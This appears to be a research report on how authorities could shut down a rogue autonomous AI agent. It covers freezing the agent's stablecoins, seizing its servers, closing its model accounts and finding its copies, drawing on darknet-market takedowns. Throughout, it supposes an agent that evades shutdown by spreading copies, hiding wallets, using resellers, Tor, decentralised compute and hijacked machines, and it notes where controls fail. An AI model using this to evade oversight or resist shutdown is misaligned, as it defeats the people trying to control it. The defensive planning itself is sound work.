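A forfeiture order changes who owns an agent's coins, but the agent can keep spending them until somebody stops it. An exchange can freeze an account it runs, a stablecoin issuer can freeze its own coins at any address, and police can get the private keys and move the coins themselves.

| | Exchange freezes an account | Issuer freezes a stablecoin | Police use the private key |
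|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The exchange, on its own or under a court order | The issuer, on its own or at an authority's request | Police, usually with a warrant |
| How fast it works | Quickly once the exchange knows which account, but finding the account can take months | Within an hour at best, but usually more than a week after the money arrives | Within minutes once police have the key, but getting it can take years |
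| What it reaches | Any coin the exchange holds for that customer | Only that issuer's coin | Any coin the key controls, including bitcoin and Monero |

### Accounts, stablecoins and keys

An exchange usually holds the keys to its customers' coins, so it can refuse a withdrawal. Coinbase's user agreement, for example, lets it suspend accounts and stop customers sending coins, according to *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026). Finding the account before it is emptied is harder. In June 2022 thieves took about $100 million from Harmony's bridge, a service for moving coins between blockchains. Nearly eight months later, the exchanges Binance and Huobi froze $1.4 million of it after the tracing company Elliptic followed the coins through a mixer, according to CoinDesk's *Binance and Huobi Freeze $1.4M in Crypto Tied to Harmony Bridge Theft* (2023). An agent that pays its suppliers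 directly may have no exchange account to freeze.

A stablecoin issuer doesn't need the holder to have an account. The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each is a program on a blockchain that records who holds how much, and each includes a blacklist that the issuer controls. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an analysis of every USDT freeze on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains up to 12 August 2026, explains how Tether uses its list:

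1. Tether signs a transaction that names the address.
2. Once the blockchain records it, the address can still receive USDT but can't send any.
3. Tether can later delete the frozen balance with a second transaction. It did this to 2,434 of the 11,045 addresses it had frozen.

Tether never needs the holder's private key for this. Any other coins at the same address stay spendable.

Police who have the private key can seize coins without help from an issuer or an exchange. The FBI found about 144,000 bitcoin on Ross Ulbricht's laptop, nearly five times as much as on Silk Road's servers, and moved the coins to its own address later that month. The laptop of AlphaBay's founder, Alexandre Cazes, helped the US government take several currencies. The government's forfeiture complaint listed about 1,605 bitcoin and 8,309 ether, along with two privacy coins, Zcash and Monero. But getting the key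 can take years. James Zhong kept the bitcoin he stole from Silk Road for nine years before agents searched his house.

An agent can't pay its bills unless it can use the key to its wallet, so the key, or a password that gives access to it, is probably on a server the agent rents. Police who copy that server may therefore be able to seize the money, unless the key is sealed inside a protected chip. They then have to move the coins immediately, before another copy of the agent does.

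### How much Tether and Circle freeze, and how quickly

Issuers can freeze money very fast in an emergency. On 29 October 2026, thieves believed to be linked to North Korea took $6.43 billion from Binance. That day, Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle froze more than $800 million (Daodu 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*). They froze most of this within an hour of the alarm, according to Chowdhary's reconstruction (2026, *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*). Including smaller freezes by others, about 44 percent of the stolen money was out of the thieves' reach a week later, by Elliptic's count (Basis Desk 2026, *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds*).

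That is probably close to the best result investigators could hope for, because Binance knew at once that it had lost the money and where the thieves had sent it. An agent that quietly earns fees and pays rent does not alert anyone in this way.

Tether freezes far more than Circle does. The addresses in Bitquery's count held $5.85 billion when Tether froze them. Tether's own total was just over $4.4 billion in April, according to The Defiant's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*, and more than $7 billion across 73 countries by November, according to 채 (2026), *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*. The Binance case probably accounts for more than half of that increase.

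*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that Circle had frozen at least $108 million on Ethereum up to August 2025. Circle froze over seven times as much on the day of the Binance theft. Its total may be low partly because police seldom asked for freezes. Range's *Onchain Enforcement* explains that police generally avoided requesting temporary freezes from Circle because victims gained nothing from them.

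It is harder to find out how long an issuer takes to act on a request, because the blockchain doesn't record when anybody asked. Bitquery instead measured the time between an address first receiving USDT and Tether freezing it. Four in five freezes came more than a week after the first money arrived, and by then much of it had gone:

| Time from first money to freeze | Share already gone on Ethereum | Share already gone on Tron |
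|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| More than 180 days | 88% | 99% |

These shares include ordinary spending as well as money moved to avoid a freeze. They also measure dollars, not addresses, so they don't describe the typical address. Among all frozen addresses on Ethereum, the median one had lost nothing.

Tether freezes funds faster when someone gives it the address. Range found that issuers often froze addresses within 24 hours of their appearing on the US sanctions list, and typically within a week, though it also found many that neither Tether nor Circle had frozen. By August 2026, Tether had frozen all 180 of the listed addresses that Bitquery checked. In other cases, most of the delay seems to come from finding the address, so investigators who have already traced an agent's wallet could reasonably plan for a freeze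 to take days instead of months.

Tether is also trying to shorten the search. On 12 November it announced a task force with Tron and Chainalysis to freeze criminal USDT on Tron without waiting for a report, but the task force has no verified results yet.

### Garantex, AudiA6 and Xinbi

Garantex, an exchange with close links to Russia, kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. It changed its wallet addresses every day, which made it hard for American exchanges to recognise and block its payments. The US Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* puts its total transactions since 2019 at $96 billion or more.

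A stablecoin freeze had a much more immediate effect. In March 2025 Tether blocked wallets on Garantex holding over 2.5 billion roubles (roughly $28 million), and Garantex suspended all services, including withdrawals, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). US authorities seized its web domains the next day, while German and Finnish police took its servers. The US Department of Justice also reported freezing more than $26 million, which may overlap with what Tether blocked.

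But Garantex's staff had a replacement exchange, Grinex. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2025 after concluding that Garantex employees had created it and moved customers' funds there. Some customers got their balances back in A7A5, a rouble-pegged stablecoin whose issuer was unlikely to help US investigators. The freeze had stopped Garantex from trading, but it left in place the staff and the customers who wanted a new exchange.

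Police recovered even less when they closed AudiA6, a laundering service for ransomware gangs, on 10 June 2026. They suspected it of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, using thousands of stolen identities and accounts. They froze €692,000 and seized €86,000 in cryptocurrency (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). Customers could get their money back in under an hour, so the service would rarely have held much of it at once. Fees of up to 10 percent could have earned the operators as much as €33.6 million, and police got only about 2 percent of that sum. The closure still mattered because police also arrested two alleged administrators and took more than 30 servers.

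Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace for scammers, mostly used USDT on Tron, which Tether can freeze. On 9 September 2026, OFAC sanctioned Xinbi and the US government restrained about $52 million of scammers' cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). This brought the task force's total to about $938 million. Xinbi had handled over $24 billion since around 2022, according to the US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* puts the figure above $36 billion.

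Xinbi had grown when users moved there after the US government acted against a rival, Huione. It is too early to tell where Xinbi's users will go.

The amounts frozen were tiny compared with the amounts these businesses handled, but most of the money they handled belonged to customers and was only passing through. The effect of a freeze on an agent depends on how much of the agent's own balance it catches. An agent may also recover less easily than Garantex did, because Garantex had staff and customers who could start again somewhere else. An agent with an empty wallet has nobody to refinance it unless its deployer or another copy still has money.

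### What a freeze does to the agent's runway

The runway is the agent's spendable money divided by what it loses each day:

runway = money ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

An agent that spends $480 a day and has $24,000 but no income can run for 50 days. If an issuer freezes 70 percent of the money, $7,200 is left, enough for 15 days. If the agent still earns $300 a day, it loses only $180 a day, so it could run for about 133 days without the freeze and 40 days with it.

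| Share frozen | Money left | Runway with no income | Runway earning $300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | 50 days | 133 days |
| 44% | $13,440 | 28 days | 75 days |
| 70% | $7,200 | 15 days | 40 days |
| 95% | $1,200 | 2.5 days | 7 days |

The 44 percent row uses the share frozen in the Binance case, so 70 percent looks somewhat optimistic. To stop the earning agent within a week, investigators would have to freeze about 95 percent of its money. They would also need to know how much money the agent has in total, and tracing often misses some of a target's addresses.

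If the agent earns $480 a day or more, it can recover from any freeze that leaves it enough to pay the next bill. Freezing all its money might still stop it if the bill comes due before the agent is next paid. Otherwise, somebody has to cut off its income or its machines to stop it.

The agent could also spend less by using a hosted model sparingly. At $30 a day, $7,200 would last 240 days with no income. Rent it has already paid would give it more time.

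A frozen stablecoin address can still receive money, which helps investigators. According to Bitquery, people paid $918 million into USDT addresses after they were frozen. If the agent's clients kept paying the old address, its income of $300 a day would be trapped too, and its remaining money would last 15 days instead of 40. This would work only until the agent noticed and gave its clients a new address, but a few days without income could shut down an agent that had almost run out of money.

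### What a freeze misses

Bitcoin and Monero have no issuer that can freeze them, so investigators need to get the private key or go through a company that holds the coins. Some tokens backed by bitcoin are easier to freeze. BitGo, which holds the bitcoin that backs a token called WBTC, may suspend transfers or redemptions, according to *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）*.

Ether has no issuer either, but a few networks that carry it can freeze it in an emergency. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can make urgent changes. In April 2026 thieves stole from the crypto project Kelp and ended up with ether on both networks. Two days later the council moved 30,766 ether, worth over $71 million, into a frozen wallet without needing the thieves' key. The other 75,700 ether was on Ethereum itself, where the council has no power. These figures come from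 the blockchain-analysis company Global Ledger, which also found that the thieves made their first transfer less than two minutes after the theft. The council might well decline to step in over a sum as small as an agent's $7,200.

Even with a stablecoin, the money may be gone before the freeze. Wu and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses they studied and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. The money left within about four minutes of the freeze in only nine cases, all in USDT. The larger amounts, about $1.5 billion in USDT, had left between a day and three months beforehand. Some of these transfers were probably ordinary business, since an owner who moves money two months before a freeze may not know it is coming.

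A public announcement gives a target time to react, so investigators should ask the issuer to freeze an address before they publish it. If they are too late, they may still be able to stop the money at an exchange. Wu and colleagues traced $309 million of the departing money to exchanges that comply with the law, and only about $40 million to mixers and swap services that don't check identities. After the Binance theft, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs likewise thought that recovering the rest of the stolen money depended on finding it at exchanges in time, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

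A freeze is even less effective against copies with separate wallets. Suppose ten copies each hold $2,400 and cost $480 a day to run. If investigators freeze seven of the wallets, they have frozen 70 percent of the copies' money, the same share as before. But the other three copies still have their full five days' money and can pay for replacements if they earn enough. Transfers between wallets can lead investigators to the ones they missed. Bitquery traced $629 million from addresses that were frozen quickly to other addresses that Tether later froze, more than twice what it could trace to exchanges.

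AudiA6's thousands of accounts show that passing an exchange's identity checks doesn't prove who is using an account. The exchange can still freeze the account once investigators have traced money to it. But investigators can't use the name on file to find the real user's other accounts, and the name may belong to a victim of identity theft. For an agent, losing the connection to its other accounts is the more serious problem, because its real identity wouldn't be in the records anyway.

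### The harm to innocent holders

Critics object that issuers can take away people's money without a trial, and sometimes take it from the wrong people. Daodu warns that this may affect an innocent person who received stolen coins in an ordinary trade. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 wallets, apparently because of a sealed civil lawsuit in the United States. The wallets seem to have belonged to ordinary businesses, and Circle unfroze at least one after public criticism, according to the website Bits of Blocks.

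Getting frozen money back can take a long time. By August 2026, Tether had unfrozen 1,303 addresses, which together held about $750 million when it froze them. Bitquery found that the median wait was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron, and that Tether publishes no route of appeal. Small holders probably fare worst, since few people would hire a lawyer to recover $600.

Bitquery treats the released addresses as wrongly frozen because only four had ever been labeled as linked to crime. But few of the still-frozen addresses had such a label either (about 4 percent on Ethereum and 6 percent on Tron), so the lack of one doesn't show that an owner was innocent. Some releases may have followed a settlement or a finished investigation, and Wu and colleagues also mention temporary tests. Even so, some owners must have waited more than a year for money that nobody had good reason to freeze.

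There is also little outside control over whose money issuers freeze. Wu and colleagues found no public US sanctions listing for more than 94 percent of the addresses, though police may have privately asked for many of those freezes. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) similarly argues that issuers in general can respond quickly because they have so much discretion, which also leads people to question whether their power is legitimate.

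The best argument for freezing coins without a court order is that a freeze can be undone and a completed payment usually can't. If Tether and Circle had waited for a court after the Binance theft, the thieves would have had days to move more than $2 billion. A mistaken freeze does damage, but the owner can get the money back, at least until the issuer destroys the coins. Tether later destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. Tether can issue replacement coins to a victim or an authority, but a wrongly accused holder would then have to recover the money from somebody else.

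This reply justifies a short freeze better than a year-long one. It is also weaker for an agent that has only earned small fees than for a $6 billion theft, because waiting a few days for a judge might do little harm. A request to freeze an agent's wallet should list only addresses that investigators have linked to the agent by more than a clustering rule, and should leave out those of the hosts and clients it traded with. The request should also set an end date that only a court can extend, name a contact for holders, and ask the issuer not to destroy any coins before a court has decided who owns them.

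## Cutting off its servers and its model

An agent that has lost its money can keep running until its next bill is due. Switching off its machine stops it at once, unless another copy is running elsewhere. Police seized the servers of all three darknet markets. Hydra is the most useful case for planning against an agent because police closed it without knowing who ran it.

### Silk Road's and AlphaBay's servers

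In June 2013 the FBI traced Silk Road's main server to a data centre near Reykjavik. At the United States' request, Icelandic police copied the server on 23 July and gave the FBI the copy. They left the original running, so the market stayed open for another ten weeks while investigators read its database. The copy led them to other servers, including a backup in Pennsylvania. It also contained an encryption key labelled "frosty@frosty", and Ulbricht had used the name Frosty on Stack Overflow.

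FBI agent Christopher Tarbell told the court that Silk Road's login page had leaked the server's address. He had typed entries into the page and looked at the data that came back, which included an IP address that didn't belong to any known Tor relay. When he entered that address in an ordinary browser, part of the login page appeared.

Ulbricht's lawyers and several independent security researchers doubted this account. They argued that the server's settings should have blocked such a visit, and that its logs seemed to show the FBI reaching a different page. Some suspected that the FBI had hacked the server. Judge Katherine Forrest never settled the question. In October 2014 she refused to exclude the evidence because Ulbricht hadn't claimed any privacy interest in the server.

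An agent has no privacy rights, but a deployer on trial could raise the same objection, so investigators should record how they found each machine. They may also need less luck than the FBI did, because visitors come to a market, whereas an agent has to contact clients, model providers and other websites, each of which can log an IP address. If the agent connects through Tor or another intermediary, that address won't be the agent's own, but the company it contacted will often still have an account to examine.

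AlphaBay had servers in several countries. Police seized servers in Canada and the Netherlands in July 2017, according to Europol, the EU's police agency, and US officials also credited Lithuania with helping. Cazes's laptop held passwords for AlphaBay's hosting accounts, which would have helped investigators check whether the raids had missed a server. With a rogue agent, investigators would have to rely for that check on hosting companies' billing records and whatever they find on the first server.

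### How German police closed Hydra

Hydra's operators rented their servers through a middleman. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Olegovich Pavlov* (2022), alleges that Pavlov's Russian hosting company, Promservice, leased dozens of servers for the market and administered them. In 2021 a data-centre operator sent the company monthly invoices of €10,038.53 in March and €9,814.67 in July. The indictment also cites repeated cryptocurrency payments to Pavlov from Hydra's wallets.

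Russian prosecutors later put the cost of the servers at 1.5 to 2 million roubles a month, or roughly $19,000 to $25,000. They said Hydra's managers periodically sent couriers to Pavlov with bags of cash, according to Digital Money Box's *Russian Investigators ‘Seized $8.2M Worth of Crypto from Hydra Darknet Server Chief’*, which repeats a report in the newspaper Izvestia. Cash rent leaves no trail on a blockchain, but an agent would have to hire somebody to deliver it, so its rent should be easier to trace than Hydra's.

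The German investigation began in the summer of 2021 with a tip from US officials that Hydra's servers might be in Germany. Investigators took many months to find out which company was hosting them, as Sebastian Zwiebel of the Frankfurt prosecutors' office explained in the BBC's *Hydra*. They then got a judge's permission to send the company a takedown notice. If the company had refused to comply, its people could have faced arrest.

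On 5 April 2022 German police seized Hydra Market's servers and closed the market, which had about 17 million customer accounts and more than 19,000 seller accounts. They also seized 543 bitcoin, then worth about €23 million, according to *Illegaler Darknet-Marktplatz „Hydra Market“ abgeschaltet* (2022), a joint announcement by prosecutors (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt) and the federal police (BKA). That was less than 2 percent of the market's sales in 2020 alone, which the announcement puts at €1.23 billion or more. Most of the money only passed through the market, as it did through the money-laundering services whose funds police froze.

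The United States charged Pavlov the same day with conspiring to distribute drugs and to launder money. He told the BBC's Russian service that his company had the necessary licences and did no more than "provide servers for rent as intermediaries", according to The Moscow Times (2022). Russia arrested him within about a week. IntelliNews' *Russia sentences darknet drug lord to life behind bars* reports that he was still awaiting sentence in December 2024. According to Digital Money Box, he testified at his trial that Hydra had paid him "a salary and bonuses" in cryptocurrency for maintaining its servers, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier defence.

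Accounts differ about the German host. The BBC calls it "bullet-proof", meaning it would knowingly take criminal customers and avoid police requests. Russian prosecutors named Hetzner, a large, ordinary German hosting company, though the source for this is weak. If they were right, Hetzner may have known its customer only as a Russian hosting firm that paid its bills. A data centre could find it just as hard to recognise an agent that rents through a reseller.

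When police closed Hydra, the German case was still against unknown operators. Investigators needed only to find the servers and get a judge's permission to act against the company that housed them. They could do the same to an agent with no operator. But the search took about eight months, long enough for an agent to move or copy itself. Zwiebel expected Hydra's operators to build another platform, and other Russian-language markets soon took over much of its trade. If an agent ran in only one place, nobody could rebuild it after a seizure unless a person had its files.

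### Copying the machine before switching it off

A computer's working memory empties when the power goes off. If the disk is encrypted, the key that unlocks it may exist only in that memory. The memory or disk of a server running an agent may hold the private key to the agent's wallet, its instructions, and the passwords for other machines it rents. Someone who cuts the power before saving this data could stop one copy of the agent but lose the best chance of finding the others.

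Many rented servers are virtual machines, which share a physical computer with other customers' machines. The hosting company can normally copy one of these from outside, memory included. The sequence would then be roughly:

1. The host pauses the virtual machine and copies its memory and disk.
2. The host blocks its network connection, so that the agent can't move money or start another copy.
3. Investigators check that the copy is complete and readable.
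4. The host shuts the machine down and keeps the original disk.

Servers with eight GPUs are often whole physical machines with one customer. Copying such a machine's memory usually requires a login or a specialist on site, so investigators should find out before the takedown whether they are dealing with one.

Some chips also encrypt memory so that even the host can't read it. Allen and colleagues explain that such a chip can conceal any or all of a program, including its inputs and outputs. The host's copy would then be useless as evidence, but the host could still switch the machine off because it controls the power.

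### Who can switch off each kind of machine

How long it takes to stop an agent depends mostly on where it runs. The times below are estimates, except those for hosts that ignore complaints.

| Where the agent runs | Who can end service | How quickly | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | The company | Minutes once it decides | A breach of its terms, such as hacking or a stolen card |
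| Small host that takes cryptocurrency | The host, or the data centre it rents from | Hours to days | A credible complaint, though the data centre may want a court order |
| Host that ignores complaints | The data centre, the network that connects it, or police | Often months | A warrant, a court order or a sanctions listing |
| Decentralised computing market | Each machine's owner, and any company that runs the market's website or payments | Minutes per machine, but the agent can rent another | Whatever convinces the owner |
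| Hijacked machines | Their owners, or police with a warrant | Minutes per machine, but weeks for thousands | Signs of infection |

A large cloud company can also search for other accounts that use the same payment details or run the same software, and close them all at once. It will want good evidence that a customer who pays on time is a rogue agent, because many legitimate customers run agents too. A payment that investigators have traced to the account, together with complaints from victims, would probably be enough. If the agent has harmed nobody, the case is harder, and the company might have to rely on a rule about who may hold an account.

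A small host may have nobody on duty at night and may know only the customer's email address. But small hosts often rent their machines from somebody else, as Promservice did. If the host doesn't answer, investigators can go to the data centre, although disconnecting the whole host would also cut off all the host's other customers.

In a decentralised computing market, people and companies list spare machines, software matches them with renters, and renters usually pay through a blockchain. An owner can disconnect a renter but may not know what the renter is running. An agent that loses one machine can rent another from a different owner, so removing it from the market could take many separate requests. However, Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". These markets may likewise depend on a company that runs the listings or handles the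 payments, and that company could cut an agent off from every machine at once. Allen and colleagues also find that decentralised infrastructure has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI, but investigators should still expect an agent to try it after cloud companies have closed its accounts.

An agent that can no longer pay for machines might hijack some. The owners would usually want to help once told, but removing the agent would take time because the owners have to be found and some machines become infected again.

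### Sanctions on hosts that shelter criminals

Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised on crime forums that it accepted "all illegal/black hat activities". According to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained to Virtualine in January 2026 about a forum that sold sexual images of children. Virtualine kept serving the forum. Nine months later, a court let the FBI seize Virtualine's web domain. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the criminal payments to such hosts that researchers tracked in 2026. Losing a domain makes it harder for a host to find customers, but it doesn't by itself turn off the machines that existing customers rent.

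Governments have also sanctioned hosting companies, which have mostly responded by changing their names. The United States sanctioned Zservers in February 2025 and Aeza Group, a company in St Petersburg, that July. Aeza had hosted BlackSprut, a Russian drug market, and Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's owners over the hosting, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*.

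After the listing, Aeza rebranded and used a British company, Hypercore, to move its IP infrastructure. In November 2025, the United States sanctioned Hypercore and Media Land, which, like Aeza, is a Russian host (Security Affairs, *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*). The EU had still not acted against Aeza that December, although the company had operated servers in Europe (Vejnbender 2025, *From Darknet to Disinfo*). The EU listed Media Land in July 2026, eight months after the United States did (IELR, *EU Imposes Sanctions on Russia for Cyber-Attacks and Destabilizing Activities*).

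Stark Industries, a host that Russian hackers often used, shows how a host can prepare for sanctions. News that the EU would sanction the people behind Stark leaked almost two weeks before the EU announced it in May 2025. During that time, Stark's network moved to a new brand under a Dutch company, WorkTitans, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports. WorkTitans got its entire internet connection from another Dutch company, MIRhosting, which the EU hadn't sanctioned. In November 2025, pro-Russian attackers used these two companies' networks more than any others against Danish government bodies, according to data that the newspaper de Volkskrant reviewed.

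Dutch investigators arrested the two companies' co-owners in May 2026 and seized more than 800 servers. Andrey Nesterenko, who founded MIRhosting, denies supporting cybercrime and says the transfer happened before the sanctions and was not meant to evade them. He also argues that closing a legitimate company would hurt many innocent people. WorkTitans' customers did receive a message that the data on their servers was permanently lost.

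An agent could easily keep running while its host changed its name and owner. If investigators need to stop it quickly, they should look for the data centre that houses the machine or the network that connects it. MIRhosting filled that role for WorkTitans. Sanctions may be more useful after a seizure, when they can discourage other companies from helping the host start again. For example, police dismantled First VPN Service, which helped criminals hide their IP addresses, in May 2026, and the United States sanctioned it in July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

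Seizing a hosting company's servers can also reveal its other customers. In October 2026, Dutch police took dozens of servers from a host in Limburg and got information on more than 3,000 customers (Gore-Langton 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*). If an agent rented several machines from the same host under different names, records like these might link the machines to each other.

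### Closing the agent's model account

If the agent relies on a hosted model, investigators can also disrupt it through the model's provider. If the provider closes the agent's account, requests will fail for the agent and every copy that uses the account. The agent's program may still run on its server, but without a model to work out what to do next, it can only follow a fallback that somebody, or the agent itself, set up beforehand.

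The model provider may also have better evidence than a hosting company because it receives the text of each request, which can include the agent's instructions, its current task and the results of its last action. If the same instructions appear in another account, the provider can investigate that account too, though a shared template alone proves little.

Resellers make it harder to cut off the agent's model. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as services that sell model access for cryptocurrency. If one model's developer blocks the agent, a reseller can still offer it dozens of others. The reseller could cut off all of them by closing the agent's account, so investigators should contact it as well as the developer. If the agent keeps working afterwards, it has found another model.

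Losing a hosted model can also make the agent much more expensive to run. An agent that had been spending $30 a day would spend 16 times as much if it had to rent eight GPUs, for a total of $480 a day, to run an open-weight model. It would probably also earn less with that model.

Instead of paying for its own GPUs, the agent might pay a company that runs open-weight models for customers. That company can close the agent's account, but many others can offer the same model, and none can stop the others from serving it. Investigators would have to contact them one by one.

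### What an open-weight model needs

If the agent downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines, only the hardware is left to cut off. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that once a powerful model's weights are public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. But the model still needs somewhere to run, and its size gives a rough idea of where to look:

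memory needed ≈ number of weights × memory per weight

A capable model in late 2026 can probably run on one server with four to eight data-centre GPUs like Nvidia's H200, though some models need more. For example, Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight provide 1,128 gigabytes. If the weights are compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes and fit on four. The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on.

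A server with eight of these GPUs can draw around 10 kilowatts and needs serious cooling. It is much more likely to be in a data centre than in somebody's flat, so a company can probably switch it off. Weaker models need far less hardware. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, to run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At $2.50 an hour, that GPU would cost $60 a day. A model this small may not earn much, but it could keep an agent running while it looked for something better.

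Nobody publishes an exact count of who owns such hardware. The largest American cloud and internet companies probably own well over half of the world's AI chips, which might leave about a third outside them. Much of that third belongs to AI developers, Chinese technology companies and specialist clouds that wouldn't rent to an anonymous customer. The share an agent could rent must be smaller, but it doesn't have to be large. If there are ten million suitable GPUs, a third are outside the biggest companies, and 1 percent of those are for rent to anyone who pays, about 33,000 GPUs would be available, or more than 4,000 servers with eight each.

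Cooperation from the biggest companies would therefore make hardware harder for an agent to get, but the agent could still rent it unless smaller sellers also checked their customers. Barnett and colleagues rate continuous monitoring of data centres as highly ready, meaning it faces no technical obstacles. They give their lowest rating to tracking a chip's location through its own hardware and to controlling consumer computers. They had large-scale AI development in mind, and a single server with eight GPUs could easily be too small for a monitoring scheme to cover.

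### When the agent has copies

Hydra ran on dozens of servers, but they all served one site, so seizing them closed it. Each copy of an agent can work by itself, so if police seize one server, another copy with money and a working model can carry on.

Suppose investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, and whether they find one doesn't affect their chance of finding another. The chance of finding all of them is 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of copies:

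- with one copy, 90 percent
- with five copies, 59 percent
- with ten copies, 35 percent

A very good search would therefore miss at least one of ten copies about two times in three. In practice, the chances of finding each copy are connected. Finding one may expose the rest if they all rent from one company or pay from one wallet, but it may reveal very little if each has its own host and wallet, so the real odds could be worse.

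Investigators also need to distinguish a running copy from a stored one. Files in an online storage account do nothing until a person or another program starts them. The agent can easily replace an open-weight model's files, so the files that matter are those holding the agent's instructions, memory and private keys, which may be small enough to keep almost anywhere. Investigators who find a payment to a storage company should ask the company to preserve the files as evidence and block access to them.

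If investigators can't find every stored copy of the agent, they can still make the remaining copies harder to run. If they emptied the wallets that the stored keys control, a revived copy couldn't pay for a server, and if they closed its model account, it couldn't work until it found another model. A copy with a separate wallet that investigators haven't found could still restart, so a server seizure works best when they reach all the copies at once.

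## Choosing the moment and the order of strikes

Preparing to reach every copy of an agent at once takes time, which the agent can use to spread. Police faced a similar choice between acting immediately and waiting in 2017, when they were close to shutting two darknet markets, Hansa and AlphaBay. They decided to run Hansa in secret for a month before closing it. Most accounts call the whole operation Bayonet, but Afilipoaie and Shortis use that name only for the AlphaBay half and call the Hansa half GraveSac.

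### How Dutch police took over Hansa

Hansa was once the largest darknet market in Europe, with 3,600 dealers at its height. Most details of the takeover come from interviews that two officers of the Dutch National High Tech Crime Unit gave for WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*. American and German authorities didn't answer WIRED's questions, so parts of the story come only from the Dutch officers.

In autumn 2016 a security company told the Dutch police that it had found a Hansa server in a data centre in the Netherlands. The administrators used this server to test new features, and unlike the live site it wasn't hidden behind Tor. Police monitored its traffic and found the live server in the same data centre and two more servers in Germany. They copied every drive. One of the German servers held years of chat logs, which included both administrators' full names and one man's home address.

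Both men lived in Germany, where police were already investigating them over a site that sold pirated ebooks. This gave the Dutch a cover story. If German police arrested the men for ebook piracy, Hansa's users would have no reason to suspect that anything had happened to the market.

Then the Hansa servers went silent. The officers think that copying the drives somehow alerted the administrators, who moved the site. The move set the investigation back by months. The same step had worked in 2013, when Icelandic police copied Silk Road's server and the market carried on as before.

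The Dutch found Hansa again in April 2017, after someone made a bitcoin payment from an address in the chat logs. Tracing software showed that the money went to a payment company with an office in the Netherlands. Police legally demanded the company's records, which showed that the payment was for a hosting company in Lithuania. The Bitcoin Fog case had left doubt about whether investigators could find a hidden server by tracing its hosting payments, but the Dutch did so here. That makes the method more promising against an agent, although the Dutch already knew that the address belonged to Hansa's administrators.

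Soon afterwards the FBI told the Dutch that it had found an AlphaBay server in the Netherlands and was nearly ready to close that market. AlphaBay was far larger than Hansa, and its users would want somewhere else to go. The two forces therefore agreed on an order:

1. Dutch officers travelled to the Lithuanian data centre with Lithuania's permission.
2. On 20 June, German police raided both administrators' homes, timing the raids to catch them at their keyboards, and seized their computers with the drives unencrypted. They signalled to the Dutch, who immediately started copying Hansa to their own servers.
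3. Under questioning, the two men gave up their passwords, including those for the chat system they used with Hansa's four moderators.
4. Three days later the site was running entirely on police servers. It had never gone offline, and neither the users nor the moderators seemed to notice.
5. On 5 July, US authorities closed AlphaBay and Thai police arrested its founder. The FBI said nothing in public.
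6. On 20 July, after 27 days in control, the Dutch closed Hansa, and police announced both operations.

Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the FBI kept quiet because it wanted AlphaBay's closure to look like an exit scam. Users would then move to another market without worrying about the police. Afilipoaie and Shortis report that many users did suspect an exit scam, especially after they noticed large bitcoin transfers that seemed to come from AlphaBay's wallet.

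More than 5,000 people a day were soon registering on Hansa, eight times the usual number. The Dutch had to stop new registrations for ten days because their law required them to track every sale and report it to Europol, and there were about 1,000 sales a day. Closing registration didn't expose them, because other markets had done the same after a rival closed.

### What police collected

A court had given the Dutch permission to run Hansa, according to IBTimes UK's *Hidden websites seized*. They used that permission to change the site's code in ways that exposed the people trading there.

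| What police changed | What they got |
|---|---|
| Saved each message before the site encrypted it | Many buyers' home addresses |
| Kept the location data in product photos, then faked a fault so that sellers had to upload their photos again | Locations of more than 50 dealers |
| Replaced a backup file for sellers with one that contacted police when opened | IP addresses of 64 sellers |
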